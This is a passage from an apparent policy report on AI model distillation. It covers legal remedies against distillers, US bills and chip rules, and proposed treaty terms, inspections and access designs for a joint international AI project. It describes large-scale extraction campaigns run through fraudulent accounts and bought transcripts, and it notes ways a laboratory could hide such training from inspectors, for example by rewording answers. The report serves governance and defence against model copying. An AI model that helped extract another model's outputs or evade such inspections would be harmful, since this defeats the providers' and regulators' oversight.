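| A developer who is not a customer buys transcripts | Not covered | Not covered |

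The last row shows the largest gap. A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors, and SenseTime may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations. Anthropic could pursue the customer who sold the transcripts. It might also sue the buyer for inducing the seller to break the contract, but it would have to show that the buyer knew about the terms. OpenAI's position is weaker under its Business Terms, which ban selling access and API keys but make the customer the owner of the answers, so the customer can normally sell them.

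The word "competing" is also open to dispute. A defence ministry that trained a model on Claude's answers and used it only internally could argue that it sells nothing and so competes with nobody. Anthropic could reply that it had lost a customer. A joint project would worry about this kind of model, so its terms should not depend on market competition.

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is meant to explain which models customers may train on Claude's outputs. They may train tools that classify, summarise or search text, but not general chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page also lists "Using Outputs as training targets for models" among the forbidden uses. Yet a summarising tool trained on Claude's summaries uses them as training targets, so the page seems to both allow and forbid it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the company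 that drafted it, but under Anthropic's terms the customer agrees that neither side counts as the drafter.

### Suing a distiller

If Anthropic sued over the 28.8 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba's operators between April and June, it would first have to prove who was behind almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Even then, its own terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. On the price assumptions used earlier for MiniMax and Moonshot, the exchanges would have cost between $1.6 million and $18 million, or roughly $60 to $720 per account. A tribunal might combine the accounts, or set the limit aside because of the fraud. If the limit held, Anthropic could recover no more than the distiller had already paid in fees.

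OpenAI's Business Terms are better drafted on this point because their limit on liability does not apply to wilful misconduct. Either company would gain more from a court order to stop using the answers, or to delete a model trained on them, than from damages. Anthropic's terms do not rule out such an order, but an American court can enforce one only against a company with staff or property within its reach.

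No provider appears to have sued anyone for distillation. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley observed that customers regularly broke providers' terms of use, and that providers had suspended accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction. They thought providers had good reason not to sue. A model's answers are mostly not copyrightable, so it is unclear what the provider is licensing, and federal copyright law may override a contract that recreates copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley expected clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses.

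Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a dispute between two American legal technology companies that suggests how such a case might go. Fastcase sued Alexi in November 2025, alleging that Alexi had trained a commercial AI product on a legal database it licensed from Fastcase in 2021. The outcome may depend on what the licence meant by "training" and "internal research". Alexi asked for an emergency order, arguing that it would lose customers without Fastcase's updated data. According to Proskauer, the court refused in December 2025 because it found the harm too speculative. Fastcase knows who its customer was and has a signed licence for a database that it organised itself, whereas a provider suing over distillation would probably lack a known defendant and have a less clear property claim.

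Copyright helps a provider even less. American courts require a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright. Even if it did, the provider would usually no longer hold it, because both companies' terms transfer their rights in the answers to the customer. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, so a distiller might never receive them, but Anthropic would still have to show that the answers were protected by copyright.

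Trade secret law fits some distillation campaigns better. American law lets people learn a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, such as a model's ordinary answers. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover the use of false accounts. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes by bot could be improper even though anyone could get a single quote from the public website. Hidden reasoning traces are the best candidate for protection because providers encrypt them and clearly mean to keep them secret. A distiller who reconstructs the reasoning from summaries and answers would have a stronger defence.

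Computer-misuse law mostly concerns how someone gained access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not broken the federal computer-misuse statute, because he was entitled to use that database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a model on the outputs may break the contract without committing computer misuse. The law applies much more clearly to someone who uses stolen API keys. An outer member's ministry would have its own valid keys, so this law would do little against it.

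Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Center for Data Innovation), concludes that existing computer-misuse and trade secret law is probably not enough against large, state-backed campaigns. Even with a valid claim, the provider has to identify the distiller, find a court with jurisdiction over it, and wait for a judgment while the student model is already in use.

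### American measures up to December 2026

The US government has made its position clear, but the latest records, from November, show no penalty specifically for distillation. The table lists the main measures in order.

| Measure | Latest known status | Consequence for a distiller |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April | None directly |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Passed a House committee 43–0 on 22 April; not law by mid-November | Public list, possible export restrictions and sanctions |
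| BLADE Act | Introduced in the Senate on 5 August; still with a committee on 20 November | Public list, mandatory export restrictions and sanctions, with a waiver |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | House bill announced 22 October | None; voluntary guidance for providers |
| Commerce Department rule on remote computing | Issued 16 November | Less access to American chips, whether or not the company distils |

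In NSTM-4, the administration promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against distillers. Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) called these steps reasonable but compared them to measures that had failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticized the administration for not saying which legal powers it would use and for ignoring the chips that distillers need.

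The two main bills would grant such powers. Under the House bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had run distillation campaigns or supplied the false accounts, and would publish a list of the distillers. An interagency committee would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

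The U.S. Senate version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), replaces both choices with duties. Commerce must add the companies to the Entity List within 210 days of the bill becoming law, and the president must freeze their property unless he certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. As of 20 November, the Senate's record of the bill listed no action since its introduction. Even if Congress had passed it on 5 December, the first listings would not have been due until July 2027.

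Just Security prefers the House bill's discretion, because a president can bargain with a penalty only if he is free to withhold it. But he may keep withholding it. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The BLADE Act's waiver looks like a sensible compromise, because it lets the president bargain but makes him explain himself to Congress if he does nothing.

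In November, the Commerce Department added Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List, though not for distillation. Apex was one of seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand added because they might divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to fight the listing, writes Stanciuc (2026) in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*.

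The October bill has a narrower aim. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance for providers on preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

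Congress could also attach distillation provisions to the annual defence bill, as Just Security suggested in the spring for the House distillation bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. It is unclear whether either version contains the distillation provisions. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the House distillation bill.

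ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's November rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify who is using their American chips. Chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, need case-by-case licences. These measures concern computing, and the article describes no restrictions on access to a model's answers.

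The chip rule may still hinder distillers more than any of the bills. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One source said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and that the chip rule could delay it further. These accounts are anonymous, and large models often run late for other reasons. Still, the accounts are some of the first evidence from the Chinese side that technical defences and chip controls slow development.

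### Objections to punishing distillation

American laboratories trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and other creators are suing them over it. The laboratories can reply that distillers broke a contract and lied about who they were, whereas much of the web was open to anyone. That difference is real, but many websites also had terms of use, and an author whose book was used for training may not see why a chatbot's answers deserve more protection than the book.

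This objection weakens the providers' moral case more than it helps the distillers' legal one, since using a false account is dishonest even if the provider behaved badly. A joint project would still have to take it seriously. Writers in the outer member countries will have produced some of its training data, and their governments will ask why the project can train on that text when they cannot train on its outputs. In return for the ban on distillation, the project could license the text it trains on and promise not to train on members' requests, as Anthropic promises its commercial customers.

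Another criticism is that the bills define the offence too broadly. Maldonado objects that the House bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and explicit protection for academic research and security testing.

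The BLADE Act has the same weakness. Breaking a provider's ban on training is enough to meet its definition of sanctionable conduct, even if the customer used its real name and one account. The bill applies to any foreign person, including those in allied countries. A French university would meet the definition if it repeated the *s1* experiment with 1,000 answers from a model whose terms forbade it. The government would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but the university's lawyers might still advise against the experiment. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, so a company could alter what counts as sanctionable conduct within a month. Henderson and Lemley argued that legislators should decide which uses of AI are harmful instead of leaving this to private terms.

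IAPS wants the law to reach further. It proposes that distillers identified by the government be treated as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law. IAPS also proposes barring federal agencies from using those distillers' models. These proposals could be compatible with Maldonado's if Congress adopted the narrower definition first. Heavier penalties under the present definition would mostly increase the risk to honest researchers.

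Retaliation is harder to deal with. China's Commerce Ministry has promised countermeasures, and Just Security points out that sanctions would also hurt American companies that provide cloud services to the accused laboratories or have built products on their open models. An outer member of a joint project could respond to a penalty more directly by leaving the project and resuming frontier training. The project therefore has to choose penalties that still leave the member better off staying.

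### Terms that a joint project could use

A project could not simply rely on American law to protect its model. The BLADE Act covers only models whose owner is a "United States person", so it might apply if the project had its headquarters in the United States but probably not if an international body in Geneva owned the model. The project needs its own terms. They might look like this in outline:

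| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | People in a member country may use answers for any lawful purpose except developing a general-purpose model. They may train registered narrow tools. |
| Third parties | Each member makes it illegal for anyone in its territory to sell transcripts for training, or to train a general-purpose model on them. |
| Liability | Each member answers for its own public bodies. It also answers for its residents if it fails to act within 30 days of a warning. |
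| Records | Anyone who trains a model above a set size registers the data, the starting model and the computing used. |
| Inspection | Inspectors may see registers, training files and data centres at short notice, and may question staff. |
| Suspension | The project reduces access in steps, and an independent panel reviews them. |

The first term depends on what a model can do, not on whether it competes, as the commercial terms do, and an inspector can check this by running the model. But a narrow tool such as a summariser is often built from a general open model, and can still write about anything after fine-tuning. The project could avoid most disputes over such tools by letting members fine-tune its own smaller models on its own computers, much as OpenAI's Business Terms allow. Members would get their tools, and the weights would never leave the project. Researchers who want to study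 distillation could apply for a licence that names the experiment and forbids releasing the student model.

The second term covers companies that buy transcripts. These companies have made no promise to the project, so contracts do not bind them, but they must obey the law of the country they work in. This is probably the greatest advantage a treaty has over terms of service. The term does not bind buyers in countries outside the project, so the project would also want members to punish the sellers.

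The terms need to define a government's liability carefully. Under international law, governments are normally responsible for their own organs and for people they direct, but not for everything private residents do. Anthropic makes a customer responsible for all activity under its account. If the same rule applied to a country with ten million users, the government would be penalised whenever one student misused an account. If the project first gives the government a warning and a deadline, it can tell whether the government tolerates distillation or only failed to prevent it.

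The penalty must also be large enough to matter. If a campaign is worth G to the member and the project detects it with probability d, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when

P > G / d

To deter a campaign worth $50 million with a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would need to be above $200 million. The 12-month limit in commercial terms might be far lower. MacAskill's plan gives cooperating countries a share of the project's equity, so the project could hold back part of each member's income from that share as a deposit. A government that badly wanted its own frontier model might accept even a large financial loss, so the threat of losing access to better models would probably have to be the main deterrent.

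### Records that nobody can rewrite later

Developers already advertise what they left out of their training data. Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "with absolutely zero distillation", according to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* (2026). An outer member's laboratory would need a way to prove such a claim.

The laboratory could start by calculating a hash for each training file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It deposits the hashes with the inspectors before training begins. The hashes reveal nothing about the files' contents, but they prevent the laboratory from quietly replacing the files later. During a visit, the inspectors choose files at random, recalculate the hashes, and read the files whose hashes match. If 2% of the documents contained the project's answers, a random sample of 150 would have a 95%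 chance of including at least one.

The laboratory could also leave the incriminating files out of the register. To let inspectors check for this, it would keep copies of the model from different points in training. The inspectors would rerun a short stretch of training from one copy to the next, using only the registered data, and compare the result with the later copy. Differences between chips can cause small mismatches, but a large one would mean that the laboratory had trained on something else or recorded the process wrongly.

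Neither check would catch everything. A laboratory could have another model reword the project's answers before registering them, and the inspectors might then take them for the laboratory's own work. The inspectors could ask for the drafts and the software that produced the text. If the laboratory had registered a million polished solutions but could provide neither, that would be suspicious, though not proof.

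### Breaches that an inspector could see

The routes to developing a model leave very different traces. This assessment assumes that inspectors can visit declared sites and read registered files but cannot search a country at will.

| Breach | What an inspector could observe | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling access | Advertisements, payments and test purchases | Small private arrangements |
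| Storing the public's answers in bulk | Copying software and full disks on a national website's servers | Copies already moved elsewhere |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Training files, or a watermark in the student | Reworded answers |
| Grading or cleaning data | Saved scores, reward models, before-and-after versions of text | Scores with no record of their source |
| Help with engineering | Requests in the project's own logs, if it keeps them | Almost everything in the finished software |
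| Large secret training run | Chip purchases, electricity use, unexplained data centre activity | A run spread over sites that nobody declared |
| Small secret training run | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The last row is a serious limitation. Fine-tuning the *s1* model took 26 minutes on 16 chips, too little for an inspector to notice in a data centre's electricity use. Coding help is almost as hard to detect, because an inspector can't tell from a piece of software who wrote it. A treaty could still ban both, but the project should treat those bans as promises that it mostly can't check.

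The treaty should therefore define as many breaches as possible in terms of missing paperwork or refused access. If it requires laboratories to register every model above a certain size, an unregistered model is a breach whatever its owner trained it on. If it requires data centres to identify their users, as the Commerce rule does for some overseas customers, an unidentified user is a breach too. Inspectors then don't have to prove distillation, which even Anthropic has found hard to do publicly.

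The project also needs grounds for sending inspectors. The BLADE Act lists signs from which officials may infer that someone was extracting a model's abilities: the volume and pattern of requests, their concentration on particular skills, coordinated use of many accounts, and timing that matches another model's development schedule. A hospital that processes 200,000 scan reports through several accounts before launching a new service could show all four. The signs are therefore weak evidence for sanctions, but they would make a good test for opening an inspection, where the hospital could show what it had been doing.

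### Suspending access in steps

Commercial terms let a provider act before a dispute is resolved. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. It need only make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Customers who object get 45 days of informal talks, then arbitration before a single arbitrator, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else.

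A government could not accept those terms for a service its hospitals and courts rely on. But the project can't wait for a full hearing either, so it would have to block suspicious accounts at once and justify the blocks afterwards. Anthropic's September report attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over the 92 days from May to July. At that average pace, a member could collect about 23 million exchanges during a two-week inquiry, several times the number required for the 24,000 programming trajectories.

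It could then proceed as follows:

1. The project blocks the accounts and tells the member why within a day. A reasonable suspicion is enough.
2. The member has 14 days to explain the traffic or admit inspectors. Meanwhile, organisations linked to the accounts get a small quota, and everyone else keeps normal access.
3. If the panel finds a breach, the member loses the newest model and any help with AI research. Its public keeps the previous model.
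4. If the member refuses inspection or repeats the breach, the project keeps its deposit and ends its access, except for named services such as hospitals.

Neither the core members nor the accused should control the panel, since core members might otherwise use a suspension to win an unrelated dispute. The treaty could also restore the blocked accounts automatically if the panel failed to rule within, say, 30 days. A distiller could try to delay the case until that deadline passed, so the panel should be able to extend the block when the accused member is withholding evidence.

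The treaty should also require a member found in breach to delete any model it trained on the answers, although inspectors watching the deletion can't rule out a copy elsewhere. Suspending the member's access to the newest model is a more reliable penalty, because a hidden copy would soon be outdated. But suspending access couldn't undo the spread of a dangerous ability.

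## Choosing an output-only design for a joint AI project

Suspending a member does not undo the copying it has already done, so a joint project has to decide in advance what kind of access to offer. Instead of the API access that AI companies sell, it could give members finished applications, research results, or a model that is six months old. All of these give a distiller less to work with than an API does, but they are also less useful to the member's public.

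### What the proposals say about copying

Proposals for joint AI projects pay far more attention to the theft of model weights than to distillation. In the MAGIC proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results from narrow systems, such as new medicines, which the consortium would check for safety before releasing them to every signatory. General-purpose systems would come later, and member states might then deploy them and share the profits. Many countries would observe the proposed moratorium, but few would take part in the most advanced research. The paper does not mention distillation. Its first stage would limit distillation anyway, because members would receive results instead of access to a model, but its second stage might not.

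MacAskill's Forethought proposal relies on API access from the start, but only to models the project chooses to make available, so it could withhold its best one. He would encrypt the weights and split them among the founding members, partly to stop other states from stealing them and building more advanced systems unsafely. He doesn't consider, in either the main text or the draft treaty, that a state might use the outputs it buys to develop its own models.

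*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares three things that leading countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. It warns that access could help people misuse a system or spread dangerous abilities, but it doesn't discuss distillation as a risk of access. It comes close in its section on data, which notes that making good synthetic data requires a powerful model and treats this as a reason why rich developers stay ahead. This also means that a country with access to a powerful model can make such data too.

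Only *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) addresses the problem directly. Shevlane argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use remotely, and that a developer can let others use the tool without giving them the information. This requires controls on how people use the model and controls to stop them from altering or reproducing it. Shevlane lists distillation, under the name "model stealing", among the ways to reproduce a model, and suggests limiting each user's queries.

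That was a reasonable answer when the leading example was GPT-3, whose answers contained little reasoning worth copying. But answers are also information. Shevlane objects to publishing a model's code because recipients can pass it on and the developer can't take it back, and both objections apply to a million worked solutions. The separation between tool and information therefore weakens as the tool's answers improve.

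### Five designs compared

A project could offer its outer members any of these five kinds of access, or combine them.

| Design | Benefit to the outer member | Routes left open | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General API with quotas | Everything the model can do, including a basis for local products | Answers, visible reasoning, grading, task-writing, data cleaning and engineering | Linked accounts; the member's own models improve soon after each release |
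| Finished applications, no API | Ready-made help with chosen tasks | Copying answers in the application's field; much more if it accepts open-ended requests | Use at machine speed; questions unrelated to its purpose |
| Specific services with reviewed results | Research and designs the member could not produce itself | Training on the released results | Requests for the working; problems that resemble training tasks |
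| Older models after a delay | Full use of a model some months old | The same as the API, but with an older teacher | The member's model matches the newest one before the member has access to it |
| Strongest model for vetted users | The best help for a few hospitals, banks or security agencies | The same as the API, if a vetted user works with a developer | Work outside the approved purpose; transcripts for sale |

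The general API is the most useful design for a country with its own programmers and companies, but it is also the hardest to protect, because a distillation campaign can go unnoticed within a quota large enough for ordinary public use. Poorer countries may benefit less from it. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and that in January 2025 a $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. A country with few programmers might gain more from a good farming or teaching application than from an API.

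Applications also let the project decide what leaves the model. Suppose a clinic uploads a scan and the application returns one of 50 possible findings. Each answer carries at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of information. A member could still collect a million findings and train its own scan reader, but the findings would be of almost no use for training a model to write programs. The project might permit such a narrow tool anyway.

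An application that writes software or answers any question gives much less protection. It returns the same kind of text as an API, and a program can operate it much as a person does. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that Anthropic did not specify in its February accusations whether the distillers had used the API, the chat application or Claude Code. He thinks that companies will restrict models to their own products if distillation becomes an extreme risk, but that no leading laboratory will withdraw its API soon. A joint project could more easily restrict its models to its own products, because it would not depend on selling tokens to developers.

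Under the reviewed-results design, the member submits a problem to the project's staff, who run the model themselves, and reviewers decide what to send back. In an early example given by Shevlane, DeepMind published AlphaFold's predictions of coronavirus protein structures before biologists had any way to query the system. Someone could train another structure predictor on such results, but not a general language model.

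Reviewing takes time, which limits how much a distiller could collect. If 200 reviewers each approve ten results a day, the project releases 184,000 in 92 days. Alibaba made more than 800 times as many exchanges with Claude over the same length of time. But *s1* improved greatly from only 1,000 worked solutions, so the project would have to withhold the model's reasoning as well as limit the number of results. Withholding the reasoning makes the results harder to trust, because an engineer who receives a bridge design needs to know why it uses those supports. Review also makes the system too slow for some routine work, since a civil servant can't wait for a committee to approve every translated letter.

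### What a six-month delay would gain

Delaying access keeps the full range of uses but makes members wait. In a hypothetical example, the project releases a model to its core members on 1 January, and an outer member needs four months of access to make a roughly equal copy.

| | Immediate access | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| The outer member gets access | 1 January | 1 July |
| Its copy is ready | 1 May | 1 November |
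| Time behind the project's release | 4 months | 10 months |

If the core members stopped development in January because the next model looked dangerous, the outer member would catch up in four months with immediate access, or ten with the delay. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, so the six extra months are a considerable gain.

The delay means worse answers for the public in the outer member country. In the earlier example, a country that makes 20 million requests a day would send about 3.6 billion requests to the older model between January and July. If the new model would correct the old one's answer in five of every hundred requests, the delay causes about 181 million worse answers. If the project releases a new model every six months, the country is always one model behind.

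The delay could make access nearly worthless. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind the closed ones this year. If that continued, the project would offer a model two months behind what anyone could download. The member would still save the cost of running an open model itself, but it would have little reason to give up frontier training for that. MacAskill's treaty wouldn't necessarily prevent open models from staying ahead of the one the project offers. Its limit of 10²⁷ operations is about 170 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so developers outside the project could keep improving open models well below the limit.

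The four-month figure for copying is also uncertain. MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within a day of its release, and fine-tuning can take hours. If copying took one month, the member would be one month behind with immediate access and seven months behind with the delay. Lambert doubts that the benefit of distillation can easily be measured as a time gap, because a student can match its teacher at one skill within weeks and never match it at another.

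However long copying takes, the delay adds six months only if the outer member can't get the new model's answers earlier. Users in the core countries would have the new model from January, and one of them could sell transcripts to the outer member's laboratory that month. The project would therefore have to police its core members' customers as strictly as it polices its outer members. The laboratory might also catch up through its own research, helped by the older model it is allowed to use.

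A fixed delay will also cover more progress as AI development speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, six months will cover what used to be a year of progress. The delay then protects the project's lead better, but the outer member's public loses more. A fixed number of months is easy to write into a treaty, but the project would have to review it often.

When an ability is dangerous, ten months are valuable only if somebody uses them to prepare. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous after defenders have used it to repair the most important systems. Outer members also have hospitals, banks and power grids to defend, so some of their organisations need the new model before the general public gets it.

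### Reserving the strongest model for vetted users

Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos. Schaefer (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that the company had limited the model to selected organisations, mostly American companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and government agencies. This left European banks, software companies and governments unable to test their defences against one of the most capable tools for cyberattacks. Being outside the vetted group can therefore put a country's security at risk if attackers get a comparable model first.

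In September, Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against the Mythos models, which is some evidence that vetting keeps strangers out. Thousands of false accounts do not help a distiller if the provider admits only organisations it already knows.

It is weak evidence about a determined member state. Unlike an outsider, the state might nominate the vetted users, and it could order a bank or hospital on its territory to hand over its transcripts. Chinese laboratories also had an easier target in Claude Opus. An outer member without a comparable alternative would have more reason to persist.

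The number of users was also small. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more than 100 organisations were cleared for Mythos 5 in June. If each of 100 organisations had a 3% chance of passing answers to a developer, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did (0.97¹⁰⁰). That calculation assumes Anthropic would notice every case. But a distiller's requests could look the same as those of a security company that sends Mythos thousands of difficult programming problems, which is what Anthropic admitted it to do.

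A project could strengthen vetting by choosing the users itself and approving each for a stated purpose. It could also run the model for them on its own computers and return only a list of flaws and repairs, which would combine vetting with reviewed results. A bank doesn't need the model's reasoning about a flaw if the repair works. The project would have to keep records of what each user asked, and many banks and defence ministries would object to that.

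The history of Mythos also shows how quickly outsiders can lose vetted access. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to give access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. On 12 June the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 19 June ENISA had lost access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, still had the preview version.

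ENISA had done nothing to cause this. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the trigger was a weakness that researchers had demonstrated in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably enforce a restriction by nationality, so it disabled both models for all users. On 30 June it restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American government organisations and participants in its testing programme, and the next day it re-released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

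A joint project should keep each member's accounts separate from the beginning, so that it can suspend one member without cutting off the others. It should also write down in advance which events justify a suspension, because a member that can lose access through no fault of its own has less reason to honor the agreement.

### Chips as a second barrier

An outer member still needs computing power to turn the answers into a model, however much it learns from them. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limits on chips hinder both ordinary training and copying. Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks attempts to stop distillation are almost impossible to enforce fully, and expects restrictions on chip sales to do far more. But he also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", and thinks it is far easier to get round an API ban than to smuggle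 tens of thousands of chips.

These arguments are compatible because answers replace only some of the computing. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating 400 billion tokens of answers, about Lambert's highest estimate for the February campaigns, takes about 8 × 10²² operations. An H100 chip running at a tenth of its top speed would need roughly 230,000 hours, so buying the answers would free 1,000 chips for nine or ten days. The saving grows if a developer would have to generate and discard many poor answers for each good one. Lambert says making synthetic data for Olmo 3 took millions of chip-hours.

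The buyer also gets answers that its own model might not have been able to produce, however many chips the buyer had. But it still needs chips for its own reinforcement learning. Dennis and colleagues likewise argue, about sharing resources in general, that data and algorithms have limited value to a country without enough chips and skilled people to use them.

MacAskill's plan includes such a barrier, though he doesn't present it as a defence against distillation. Only members may buy frontier chips, which he defines as the H100 or better. Non-members in good standing get API access but can't buy these chips. This restriction would do little to prevent small-scale copying, because a country could fine-tune a model like *s1* on chips it already owned. At the H100 speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates, fine-tuning *s1* took about 10¹⁹ operations, which is a hundred-thousandth of the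 10²⁴ limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC and a hundred-millionth of MacAskill's limit.

The barrier works much better against further development than against copying. A member with a few hundred old chips could fine-tune open models on the project's answers, but it would struggle to run large-scale reinforcement learning or pretrain a successor. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit as algorithms improve. Good training data from the project's model is another reason to lower it, since such data lets a developer do more with the same computing power.

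The project could therefore base each member's access on how many chips it has. A member with very few could have the general API, because it can't do much with the answers beyond using them. A member with large data centres poses a greater risk, and might get applications, a model released after a delay, and the newest model only for vetted work. But the project would have to count chips rented abroad as well as those in the country, and repeat the count before every release. It would also give the worst terms to the countries best able to leave and build a rival.

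### Why outer members may refuse the bargain

Strict separation leaves a country permanently dependent on a service that others can withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country's economy and public services rely on foreign AI, its suppliers could threaten to cut it off unless it adopts certain policies. They add that a ban on developing competing models could undermine a country's ability to develop its own technology. An output-only tier needs such a ban. Dennis and colleagues compare the ban with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for global security, and whose lasting inequality has become increasingly contentious.

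The June shutdown made this fear much more concrete. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes it as the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access, and reports renewed European calls for countries to control their own models, computers and data. *Dependence Day?*, a paper from France's council on AI and digital technology (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), warns that AI may be turning from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few actors control.

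Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Union and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI, even while Washington restricted their access to frontier models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. Some governments may therefore accept dependence if they get a say in the rules.

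MacAskill's plan gives the outer members little say. Declaring that a country is no longer in good standing takes two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% and the other founding members 15% between them, so the founders could make that declaration without the outer members' votes if they agreed. The founders would also have switches to turn off the project's data centres, as protection against American misuse, but the outer members would not.

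Intelsat's members had a better deal. They shared in its technical information, and according to Forethought's history, the founding agreement of 1964 was only temporary. Its replacement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%. Members still set up their own systems. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional systems such as Eutelsat and ArabSat followed in the 1980s. This competition was mostly healthy for a communications network, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI project that is meant to have a monopoly so that it can slow down.

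From the start, European governments had considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but they realised that their technology was not good enough. Middle powers today are in a stronger position, because they can start from open models that are only months behind the frontier. A wealthy government could easily pay for a training run like Kimi K2.5's, at about $8 million, and for the much more expensive research behind it. MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI", a rival programme by other democracies, among the threats that could persuade the United States to form a joint project. Joining the project would not remove the option of building a rival.

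Distrust also gives members a reason to distil. If a government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing access each year, then by its own estimate it has a 41% chance of losing access within five years. Such a government would be prudent to save answers while it can and keep a laboratory ready to use them. The project might take this as proof of bad faith and tighten its controls, which would make the government trust it even less.

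In the forum discussion of Forethought's Intelsat report, one reader suggested that it might be impossible to keep the technology from spreading through a multilateral project, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. That conclusion is too strong if the alternative is a race among national projects, which would also leak. But the risk of spread is a good reason not to base the whole agreement on secrecy.

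The project could reduce outer members' fear of being cut off by giving each one a fallback. It might keep the locked weights of a year-old model in a data centre on the member's territory. An independent panel would unlock them if the project withdrew service without the panel's approval. If open models of similar strength were already available, the member would gain little ability to develop models, but hospitals that relied on the service could keep working. The project would first have to check that the old model had no dangerous ability that open models lacked, because it could never take the weights back once they were unlocked.

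Countries close to the frontier might still refuse, and full membership may be a better offer for them. Under MacAskill's plan, they could buy a share of the project, vote on its decisions and buy frontier chips, while the founders kept control of the weights. A lack of chips would then no longer hold back the members most able to develop their own frontier models, so the project would have to rely on inspecting their large training runs. But it would have inspectors in data centres that might otherwise have belonged to a rival.
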